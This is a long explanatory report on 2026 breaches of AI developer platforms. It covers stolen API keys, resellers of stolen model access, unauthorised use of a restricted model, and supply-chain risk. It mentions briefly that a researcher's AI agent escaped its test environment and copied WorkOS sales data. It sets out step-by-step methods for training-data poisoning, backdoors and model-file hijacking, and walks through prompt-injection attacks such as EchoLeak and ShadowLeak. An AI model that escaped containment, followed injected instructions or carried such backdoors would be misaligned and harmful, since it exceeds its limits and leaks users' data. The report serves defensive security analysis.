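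The Cursor attack also depended on old material, although the integration itself was current. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old when the attacker used the credentials in them, and some of those credentials still worked. The attacker then reached repositories that Cursor had archived. Nobody has said whether the credentials were dormant or in daily use, or whether Cursor and Fireworks still needed the old traces. If Cursor had deleted the traces after training, or replaced the credentials regularly, the key might not have given the attacker access to anything beyond the bucket.

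A dormant credential was involved in a break-in the same month at Comet, which makes Opik, a tool for testing and monitoring AI applications. Between 24 and 26 October, an intruder used an API key from an inactive user account to enter several of Comet's internal test workspaces, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026). The account had neither administrator rights nor access to customers' workspaces, but a flaw in Opik helped the intruder obtain 29 keys to AI providers' services. Comet learned of the problem when one of those providers noticed unusual activity.

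## How is stolen access used to run someone else's model?

The intruder at Comet obtained 29 keys to AI providers' services. A thief can use such a key to run a model at the key owner's expense, but to copy the model's weights, the thief would need access to the storage that holds them and would have to transfer a large amount of data.

Most of the intruders who broke into AI platforms in autumn 2026 seem to have been looking for keys, though the technology news site Techzine reports that Google's investigators have also found thefts of organisations' own models.

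Attackers can also use stolen access to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. This takes a great many answers. Techzine mentions campaigns against Google's models that sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts. Attackers with stolen keys can charge their prompts to the keys' owners.

### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

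The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen access to run someone else's model, and dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. The name is modelled on cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. By January 2026 there was an organised trade in stolen access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a group that found exposed AI systems, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Cohen and Fogel's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about two months.

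Thieves get the keys from public code, from stolen cloud logins or from companies that store keys for their customers, and then test whether the keys work. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, followed two business customers' keys stolen from this kind of company. The first test came within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For days afterwards, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Both keys normally carried heavy traffic, so their owners would have had trouble noticing the extra calls.

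The thieves began using one key heavily four days after the first test. They made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or roughly seven a second, before someone shut off their access. If the owner had replaced the key during those four days, the thieves would have got very little out of it.

A reseller puts many stolen keys behind a gateway, a program that passes each buyer's request to a model using whichever key is available. Buyers generally don't see the keys. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google calls these resellers "LLM Mixers". Some buyers want a discount. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) noted that others cannot buy access legitimately because a provider has banned them or they live in a country under sanctions.

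Demand seems to be growing. According to SecurityBrief, Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026. Techzine reports that the resale price in one large campaign was 40 to 60% below retail.

### What the victims pay

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins that its Mandiant investigators handled, reports fraudulent charges that exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) adds that the victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

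In one of these cases, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use and left the victim with almost $1 million in costs. The reseller paid nothing for each call, so it had no reason to limit customers' use. It would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in $1 million, so the victim may have lost far more than the reseller earned.

Google's figures describe the worst cases. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that Google gives neither the number of victims nor the total loss, so nobody can calculate an average. In 2024, Sysdig had already put the potential cost at more than $100,000 a day. Google adds evidence that thieves have run up bills of that size.

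Several of the victims Google described had never turned on the AI services that appeared on their bills. The thieves got into their cloud accounts and activated the services themselves. A company that builds nothing with AI can therefore be a victim, and thieves can get in through an old integration unrelated to AI if its credential has enough permissions in the cloud account.

Victims may also notice late. Unit 42 attributes this to fragmented billing and to services that scale without limit by default. At METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a thief used a stolen key to consume $600,000 of credits. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that the theft happened in March 2026 and that METR did not realise for weeks. METR was not paying for the credits, so it lost no money, but it probably also received no invoice that would have alerted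 it.

### Why the companies in between hold so many keys

An application that uses models from three providers needs a key for each. Instead of giving every programmer all three keys, a company can store them in a tool that forwards the programmers' requests to the providers. OpenCode, which makes software for coding agents, sells a service called Console that works this way. Console keeps each team's provider keys and uses them on the team's behalf, so individual members never see them (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*).

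Keeping provider keys in Console is a sensible precaution inside the team, because the company can close a departing programmer's account without replacing the keys. But Console has to send the keys to the providers, so it holds the keys of every team that uses it in a form it can turn back into the originals. Encrypting the database protects the keys from a thief who copies only the database, but does much less against an intruder who controls the software that decrypts them.

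Evaluation and monitoring tools also collect keys because they run test questions through customers' models. Hosting companies collect them because developers put keys in environment variables. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, adds managed databases and programmers' laptops to the places where copies accumulate. A company may have four or five copies of the same key, any of which a thief could use.

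Companies that run their own gateways take on the same risk. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet accepted an example administrator key, which exposed the provider keys behind them.

Read and McCarthy list nine AI developer platforms, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October 2026. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, had counted another 20 related incidents. Both counts come from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, and neither is a count of confirmed LLMjacking. The platforms' own disclosures vary widely in what they establish.

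One of the larger known losses came through Railway, a hosting company. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that intruders exploited a previously unknown flaw in Railway's build systems, stole customers' AI keys and cloud credentials, and ran up roughly $740,000 in unauthorised AI use.

### Braintrust and OpenCode Console

Braintrust makes software for testing and monitoring AI applications. On 4 May 2026, it discovered that someone had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which held secrets that customers used to connect to AI models. According to the company notice quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026), Braintrust had confirmed that the incident affected one customer and was still investigating reports from three more of suspicious jumps in their AI use. It warned every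 customer with a stored provider key as a precaution, so the number of warnings is weak evidence of the number of thefts.

Braintrust also planned to record when each key changed and who changed it. Those records would help a customer find keys that nobody has changed for years and keys that an intruder has altered.

OpenCode had a breach on 16 October that it said involved only Console. It notified 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider, that their keys "may have been exposed". That percentage does not apply to the figure of about 13 million monthly users that Poireault gives for OpenCode, which covers its whole coding product.

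OpenCode connected the break-in to a "large-scale distillation attack", which implies that somebody used the exposed keys. Read and McCarthy mention social media posts about resulting bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars, but these posts are anecdotal. OpenCode did not say in its notice how many of the keys the attackers used or whose model they were trying to imitate.

### Northflank, Trigger.dev and WorkOS

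*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes incidents that three more companies disclosed between 30 October and 2 November. The incidents had less in common than their joint coverage suggests.

On 30 October, Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, told customers to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. This was a precaution and does not establish that every variable leaked, but customers had reported unauthorised use of AI keys stored on the platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), Northflank had not said how the intruder got in or how many customers the breach affected.

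Northflank's engineers looked at an alert within a minute of its arrival at 11:43 UTC. According to the times in KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), Northflank told customers to replace every key a little over two hours later. Thieves who test stolen keys within half an hour could have done so well before even the customers who acted on the warning at once.

Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, disclosed less. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, confirms that an attacker read environment variables belonging to some of its customers. Some of those variables probably contained AI keys, given what developers use the service for, but Allam does not mention AI keys or any misuse.

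The WorkOS incident was a data breach, not LLMjacking. WorkOS sells login and user-management software. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), said that someone had used an AI-assisted attack tool to get into an internal application for its sales staff. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped from its test environment. An outside forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against WorkOS's logs. The agent had copied sales and support data, and the researcher reported deleting all of it. WorkOS did not report the loss of any AI keys.

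Of the three disclosures on 4 November, one was a theft of AI access, one was not, and it was unclear whether the other was.

### How much of this access was inherited?

Several of these break-ins involved something old, though it was usually on the supplier's side.

| Company | How the intruder got in | Inherited or current? |
|---|---|---|
| Braintrust | A cloud account, by an unpublished route | Current, as far as is known |
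| OpenCode Console | A legacy system that OpenCode was shutting down | The system was a leftover; whether customers still used the keys is unknown |
| Northflank | Not published | No sign of inherited access |
| Trigger.dev | A flaw that it has since blocked | No sign of inherited access |
| WorkOS | A weak development credential on an internal tool | The tool was in use, but on an old platform |
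| Railway | A flaw in its build systems | Current |
| Zeabur | Its own leaked credentials | Old credentials that it had failed to replace |
| LiteLLM | A key that it had published by mistake | An exposed key that it had failed to cancel |

Heaton reports that administrator tokens at Zeabur, a small hosting company, had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. After an earlier breach in August 2026, Zeabur replaced its credentials but missed these tokens. In October an intruder read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts, and the company is now closing.

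In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key in October to take control of LiteLLM's code and later distributed a version that stole users' credentials. Within about four and a half hours of uploading that version, the attacker was checking which AI models the stolen Amazon logins gave access to.

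Both companies failed to cancel a credential after learning of a danger, as did Gainsight if the attackers' story is true. These are not clear cases of inherited access, because each company may still have had its original reason for holding the credential.

Read and McCarthy's two stolen customer keys were in regular use, so deleting forgotten keys would not have protected their owners. Other customers may have lost keys left over from trying a product. For OpenCode users, Poireault passes on advice to list every key ever stored in Console, including those that other administrators added. A thief can run up the same bill with a key from an abandoned trial as with one in daily use. Misuse of the abandoned key should be easier to spot, because any traffic is suspicious, but only if somebody still checks the account.

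### The restricted Mythos model

As far as the accounts show, customers could buy access to all the models in these cases. In April 2026, however, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations were supposed to use it to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

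*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor. Bloomberg said the members had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when it published.

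The group could use the model, but nobody reported that it had copied the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline.

Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. In those statements, Anthropic did not name the vendor or confirm the contractor's role or the connection to Mercor. The group did give Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access but weaker evidence of how it got in or what else it did.

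If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor was still working for Anthropic and the vendor environment was in use, so removing old integrations would not have kept the group out. The information from Mercor was a leftover in a sense, but cancelling a token does not take back information that people have already read.

For a public model, the main direct harm of unauthorised use is the account holder's bill. The provider has already decided to let the public use the model, so the thief gets something that most people can buy, with the same built-in safeguards. Stolen access also causes wider harm by hiding who is using the model and making large automated attacks cheaper.

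Restricting Mythos to approved users was itself a safety measure, and each unapproved user weakened it. Their use cost little, so spending alerts might never have gone off. Unusual requests might not have stood out because the approved organisations were supposed to be looking for security flaws. According to Jungco, Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated cyberattack, which would normally take human professionals days, in several of its attempts. A few hours with such a model could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a month with an ordinary one.

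A limited release still gives some protection against stolen keys. When the thieves in Read and McCarthy's cases requested Claude Fable 5.1, the calls failed, probably because the customers' accounts did not include it, and the thieves had to use an older model. But the fewer accounts that can open a model, the more each one is worth to a thief, and even a release limited to 40 organisations can reach many people. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of employees across those companies probably had access. He also argued that China must therefore have the model too, but that is a guess.

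Anthropic could also end the group's access once it found the route, which it could not do if the group had stolen a copy of the weights. Ending access limits only the harm from further use. An unauthorised user who had already used the model to find a serious flaw in widely used software would still know about the flaw.

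## Could an intruder alter a model or its training data this way?

Most of the intruders described so far copied data or ran models at someone else's expense, but changing a model takes a different kind of access. According to Microsoft (2023), whoever creates a signed link to its Azure storage can choose whether the link's holder may read, write, list or delete files. Read permission is enough to steal data, while write permission lets an attacker replace a finished model with an altered copy or poison training data, which means planting examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. Some ways of altering a model don't require a stolen credential.

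| What the attacker wants to do | Access needed | Stolen or leaked credential needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy training data or weights | Permission to read the storage | Usually |
| Poison a private training set | Permission to add or change its files | Usually |
| Poison data gathered from the public web | The ability to post on a site that the developer collects | No |
| Replace a model where its owner keeps it | Permission to write to its repository or bucket | Usually |
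| Replace a model whose publisher has gone | An account registered under the old publisher's name | No |
| Change the training as it runs | Code inside the training software | No, if the developer installs the code |

Some integrations need write permission. The labelling company in the earlier example has to return its labels, so a thief with its old key could probably add files as well as read them. Read-only access can also lead to write access. The attacker who started with Cursor's read-only key ended up altering an extension.

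### Two exposures that gave write access

In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found a public code repository where Microsoft's AI research division told visitors to download image-recognition models from a signed storage link. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link covered the whole storage account instead of just the models. This was the leak of 38 terabytes of private files that RAND cites. Anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete files in the account, including the models.

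The models were in a file format that can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. An attacker could therefore have added malicious code to every model in the account, and Microsoft's instructions would have sent users to the altered files.

The link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended the date to 2051. The original expiry gave Microsoft a chance to check whether the link was still needed and what it covered, but the link stayed in place for almost two more years.

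An administrator would have had trouble finding the link, because Azure keeps no record of links of this type. It creates them on the user's own computer by signing them with the account's key. To cancel one, the administrator has to replace the key, which breaks every other link signed with it. Wiz says attackers who get into a storage account can also create their own links to keep their access.

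Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft says its own scans of public code had already detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false alarm. It has since fixed that fault and expanded the detection it supplies to GitHub to cover any storage link that has excessive permissions or stays valid for too long. It found no exposure of customer data. The link was still being used to share models, as originally intended, but it gave far too much access.

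The second exposure involved many organisations. In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face access tokens, then used Hugging Face's API to check which ones worked and what they allowed. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports 1,681 valid tokens. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of them could write to organisations' accounts.

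The tokens gave Lasso full control of the accounts behind the Llama 2 (Meta), Bloom (BigScience) and Pythia (EleutherAI) model families. To demonstrate this, the researchers created a model repository named "test" in Meta's account. They could also write to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads. An attacker with the same tokens could have poisoned other developers' training data without entering those developers' systems.

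Lasso also found that an older type of token, which belonged to organisations, still gave read access but not write access after Hugging Face had retired it. Hugging Face had blocked these tokens in its software library, but after a small change to the library, the researchers used one to download a private Microsoft model. An intruder could therefore have used these tokens to steal a model but not to alter one.

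Hugging Face closed this gap after Lasso reported it, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and others revoked their exposed tokens the same day. Lanyado urged Hugging Face to scan constantly for leaked tokens. Hugging Face now scans for leaked credentials, malware and suspicious code in model files, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Digregorio and colleagues also found six previously unknown flaws in tools whose makers promoted them as secure. These flaws let a model file run an attacker's code, so users can't rely on a "safe" setting to protect them from a tampered file.

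A write token for a well-known account is more useful to an attacker than one for an unknown account. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that many models need their own code to work, and that users are more willing to run this code when they trust the publisher. An attacker who hijacks a maintainer's token can exploit that trust.

An integration can be the weak point even when it is current and model owners approved it for a sensible reason. Hugging Face has a bot that converts models to Safetensors, a file format designed to be safer, and proposes the converted version to the model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes researchers who built a malicious model that let them impersonate the bot. They could have sent changes to any model whose owner had approved the bot, and replaced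 users' models.

### Model names that outlive their publishers

Developers often load a model by giving the names of its publisher and the model, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. Hugging Face lets anyone register the name of a deleted account, which also makes the ghost tokens described earlier possible. In research published in 2025, Unit 42 illustrates the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images:

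1. A company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, and DentalAI's models move to the buyer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so dentists' software keeps working.
2. DentalAI's administrators delete its old account, which frees the name.
3. A stranger registers the name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name. The redirect stops working, and the dentists' software loads the stranger's model.

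The dentists never see an interruption. If DentalAI had deleted its account without transferring the models, the dentists' software would have failed to load the model, and somebody would probably have investigated.

Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. Once the service deployed the model, they could control the environment it ran in. On Google's service, that environment was isolated and had limited permissions. On Microsoft's, they got the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They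 also found thousands of open-source projects that loaded models under names anyone could register.

Google now scans daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that the problem remained for anyone who loads models by name alone.

This is closer to inherited access than either of the 2023 exposures. The publisher has gone, but a line in the company's code still refers to it by name, and probably nobody has reviewed that line since. Even if the company revoked every grant it has ever issued, its code could still load the stranger's model.

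### How much poison does an attacker need?

An intruder who can write to a training set still has to add enough material to change the model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published evidence against the earlier assumption that this requires controlling a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

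Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models were trained on an amount of data proportional to their size. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers aimed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters the trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish.

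The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. After the trigger, the models' perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicated visibly damaged text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

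The same study tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what an ordinary company does with its own data. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. An intruder with a write key therefore might not need to know how large the company's dataset is.

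However, the pretraining result covers a simple behaviour that does little damage. The researchers did not test whether those backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that continued training on clean data could weaken a similar backdoor. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

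A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, one meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered a trigger. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived the clean training, but its strength depended heavily on the trigger and the amount of poisoned text.

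| Study and hidden behaviour | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a phrase | 250 documents | Worked at all sizes up to 13 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues: run a program when a file path contains a certain company's name | 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues: run a program after a rare string of characters | 0.1% of the data | 10.5% of prompts |
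| Hu and colleagues: the same, with less poison | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the attack worked at least once in 32 tries, so the chance of success on any one try is lower than the reported rate. The table gives their results for the largest model. The attack worked on only 13.1% of prompts with the file-path trigger for the smallest model, so larger models seem to be more vulnerable.

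The attack that made an agent run an attacker's program nine times out of ten used about 2,000 times as many documents as the 250 in the other study, although its documents were shorter. The two studies therefore don't show that 250 documents can achieve that success rate. However, Hu and colleagues did not report how well the file-path trigger, by far the stronger of the two they tested, works with only a few thousand documents.

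The most effective poison in the experiments was ordinary prose, such as a technical note stating that a certain file path calls for a certain command. Example conversations in which an assistant ran the command were much less effective. If a company trains models on its own documentation, an intruder with write access to its internal wiki could plant such notes, and an employee who came across one might take it for a routine entry.

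An attacker may not need a stolen credential to poison training data taken from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could do so through public discussion pages. The difficulty is getting the text collected and past the developers' filters. Anthropic likewise says of its own study that attackers were already limited mainly by their ability to get material into a training set, not by how many documents they could write. A write key to the finished dataset could remove that obstacle by letting the attacker add text after filtering. Since public data may be open to poisoning without a credential, forgotten write access is likely to be most useful against private training sets.

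### A hostile component in the training software

An attacker whose code runs inside the training software may need only one poisoned example. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models. Such programs accept outside extensions because no single developer can support every type of chip. For speed, the extensions can work directly on the data and weights in memory.

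The attack also requires someone outside the training software to place an altered image in the training data. The image has a trigger, a false label and a faint noise pattern known to the extension. The extension then does the following:

1. It compares each training image with the noise pattern, by multiplying the two point by point, adding up the results and scaling the total. An ordinary image scores close to 0, and the marked image scores about 0.05.
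2. It removes the noise, so that the model learns the trigger instead.
3. It saves the image and feeds it into later rounds of training, 200 times in the most extreme setting.
4. Each time, it multiplies the image's influence on the weights by five.

The image's influence is then about 200 × 5 = 1,000 times greater than it would normally be. Rahaman and colleagues tested this with an image classifier on three standard collections of pictures. With one poisoned image and no extension, the trigger caused the intended mistake in 0.1% to 3.2% of cases. With the extension, the rate was between 92.0% and 97.7%. (The paper's introduction gives "over 97%" for all three collections, but the detailed results support this only for CIFAR-10.)

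These backdoor tests used image classifiers, so they do not show that one document could do the same to a language model. The researchers ran the main experiments with scripts that imitated the extension, but then built the extension into ONNX Runtime and confirmed that the attacks worked there.

The researchers tested whether the extension could steal a company's training settings, such as the learning rate, by hiding them in tiny changes to a language model's finished weights. Anyone who knew the secret code could read the settings from the published model, and the researchers recovered them without error in all 57 runs. The extension didn't need to open a network connection, because the company would release the stolen information along with the model.

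The developer installs the extension as a package, so revoking old tokens would not remove it. But an old integration could help with the other half of the attack, which is placing one image in the training set. A former labelling company's key would be enough for that if it still had write access.

### Has anyone done it?

The published accounts of the Salesloft, Gainsight, Klue, Vercel and Fireworks incidents do not report any change to training data or weights. Wiz, Lasso and Unit 42 showed that outsiders could have replaced models, but did not report that an attacker had done so.

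Attackers do sometimes use stolen access to make changes, as Cursor's attacker did. Siddiq and colleagues also cite earlier research on malicious model files in circulation. These files stole credentials or gave attackers remote control of the victim's computer. In those cases, the attackers used the model file to deliver an ordinary malicious program.

Money may partly explain the absence. A thief can resell a stolen key within days. Someone who poisons a dataset has to wait for the company to train on it and release the model, and then get the trigger into the model's input. An extortion group has little reason to do this when it can threaten to publish the data it has already copied. A state or a patient competitor might have more reason to poison a dataset.

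Poor detection could explain much of the rest. Thefts are often discovered because thieves send threats or run up bills, whereas a poisoner would want to go unnoticed. Ordinary tests might also miss the poisoning. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never tried to run the attacker's program without the trigger. Rahaman and colleagues found that two filters caught 72% to 98% of poisoned images when those images made up 2.5% of the data, but almost none when they made up 0.5% or less.

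The lack of known poisoning cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Suppose attackers had poisoned ten models, and each case independently had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none would become public is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real rate, but for a well-hidden backdoor it is probably nearer 10% than 50%.

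Replaced model files are somewhat easier to detect than altered training data. Scanners can find malicious code in a file, and Hugging Face keeps models in repositories that record each change, so an owner can look for changes that nobody on the team made. A storage bucket may keep no such history. For almost three years, anyone who found Microsoft's link could overwrite models, and the company's public account does not mention whether anyone checked the model files for changes.

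## What changes when an AI assistant receives existing permissions?

Most of the integrations described so far do one job, such as copying sales records or returning labelled images, but a workplace assistant searches for whatever its user asks about. The assistant may be new and properly approved, but it works with permissions the user has collected over years, including some nobody remembers granting.

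Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a typical example. When an employee asks a question, Copilot works roughly like this:

1. It searches the company's mail, files and chats for relevant passages. According to Microsoft, this search reads only what the employee is authorised to access, and Copilot returns an encrypted file only if the employee has the right to view it.
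2. It adds the passages to the question and sends everything to a language model.
3. The model writes an answer based on both.

An assistant from another company usually reaches the same material through a separate OAuth grant for each service. These grants are generally delegated permissions, like the one Bob gave NoteNinja. In both cases, the assistant can normally open whatever its user can, so its access depends on which folders colleagues have shared with that user.

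### A folder that everyone can open

Suppose in 2021 a machine-learning team shares a folder with the whole company because two people in another department need it. The folder holds evaluation questions and answers, and a text file with a key to the training bucket. The project ends and the engineer who created the folder leaves. All 3,000 employees can still open it, but perhaps five know it exists.

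In 2026 the company turns on an assistant. A salesperson preparing for a meeting asks how the company tests its support model, and the assistant answers using the folder. Someone who had stolen the salesperson's password could ask the assistant for storage keys and get the text file.

The assistant doesn't change anyone's permissions, but it makes the existing path from the salesperson's account to the training bucket much quicker to find. An ordinary keyword search might also have found the folder, but the searcher would have had to guess the right words, whereas an assistant can match a question to a document by its meaning. The faster search would particularly help an extortion group in a hurry.

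In its preparation steps for Copilot, Microsoft tells administrators to reduce accidental oversharing, make sure every SharePoint site has a valid owner and clean up unused sites. An unused site with no owner is much like an inherited integration.

### How an outsider can steer the assistant

An outsider can influence an assistant without logging in, by getting text into something it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages together and may follow an instruction in a passage as though the user had given it.

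The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at the security company Aim Security found in Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how one email could make Copilot leak confidential information:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like a business request, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, but its instructions are meant for Copilot.
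2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with the internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The link is in a format that Microsoft's link filter misses.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. It would block an unknown site, so the request goes through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passes the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

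The employee doesn't have to click anything and may notice only a broken image. The attacker never holds a token or password.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only that the method worked. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also let an attacker use an email to collect information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link to send the information out.

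According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing this type of link and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Doing so restores a clear boundary but makes the assistant less useful, because many questions at work are about mail from customers and suppliers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to Copilot's that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed it. The flaw was fixed in early August 2025, about two months after it was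 reported.

A web address can hold only a small amount of text, so an attack like EchoLeak could leak a storage key or a description of a training method, but not a large set of weights.

An old integration could deliver the hostile text. Suppose a company ended a customer survey years ago, but the web form still posts replies to a chat channel that the assistant can search. An outsider could use the form to send instructions to the assistant, which can read far more than that channel. Someone reviewing the form's permissions would probably consider it harmless because it can only add messages. None of the incidents described here involved this route, but EchoLeak required only that the attacker's text be somewhere Copilot would find it.

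### When a platform confuses one app with another

An assistant that connects to many services needs a place to store the tokens that give it access. If 1,000 employees each connect five services, the platform behind the assistant may hold tokens for 5,000 grants. An intruder could steal the tokens, as Push Security believes happened at Context.ai. A flaw in how the platform connects accounts can also give an attacker access, even if the token store stays secure.

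Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, studied this second problem on integration platforms, which include automation tools, virtual assistants and smart-home systems. These platforms let outside developers add apps to a marketplace, and each app can bring its own authorization server. The platform therefore has to keep track of which app a user is connecting. The researchers found that an attacker could exploit mistakes in this tracking:

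1. The attacker adds an app to the platform, and the victim starts to connect it.
2. The platform sends the victim's browser to the attacker's login page, with a label recording that the process began with the attacker's app.
3. The attacker's page forwards the browser to a genuine service, such as Dropbox, but keeps the label.
4. Dropbox issues a one-time code for the victim's account. If the victim has connected Dropbox to the platform before, it may do so without showing a consent screen.
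5. The code returns to the platform, which reads the label and sends the code to the attacker's server.
6. The attacker submits the code from their own account on the platform. The platform exchanges it for a token, and the attacker can now use the victim's Dropbox.

Step 4 also shows that a connection the victim made years ago and forgot can remove the warning that might have stopped the attack.

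Some platforms were vulnerable to the reverse attack, which connects the attacker's Dropbox account to the victim's profile. The victim's files then go to an account the attacker can read.

| Type of platform | Tested | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow automation | 6 | 4 |
| Virtual assistants, including a leading language-model platform | 8 | 8 |
| Smart home | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 16 |

Of the 16 vulnerable platforms, 11 allowed account takeover and five allowed only the reverse attack. On nine of them, the victim only had to click a link. Luo and colleagues used their own test accounts and reported no real attacks.

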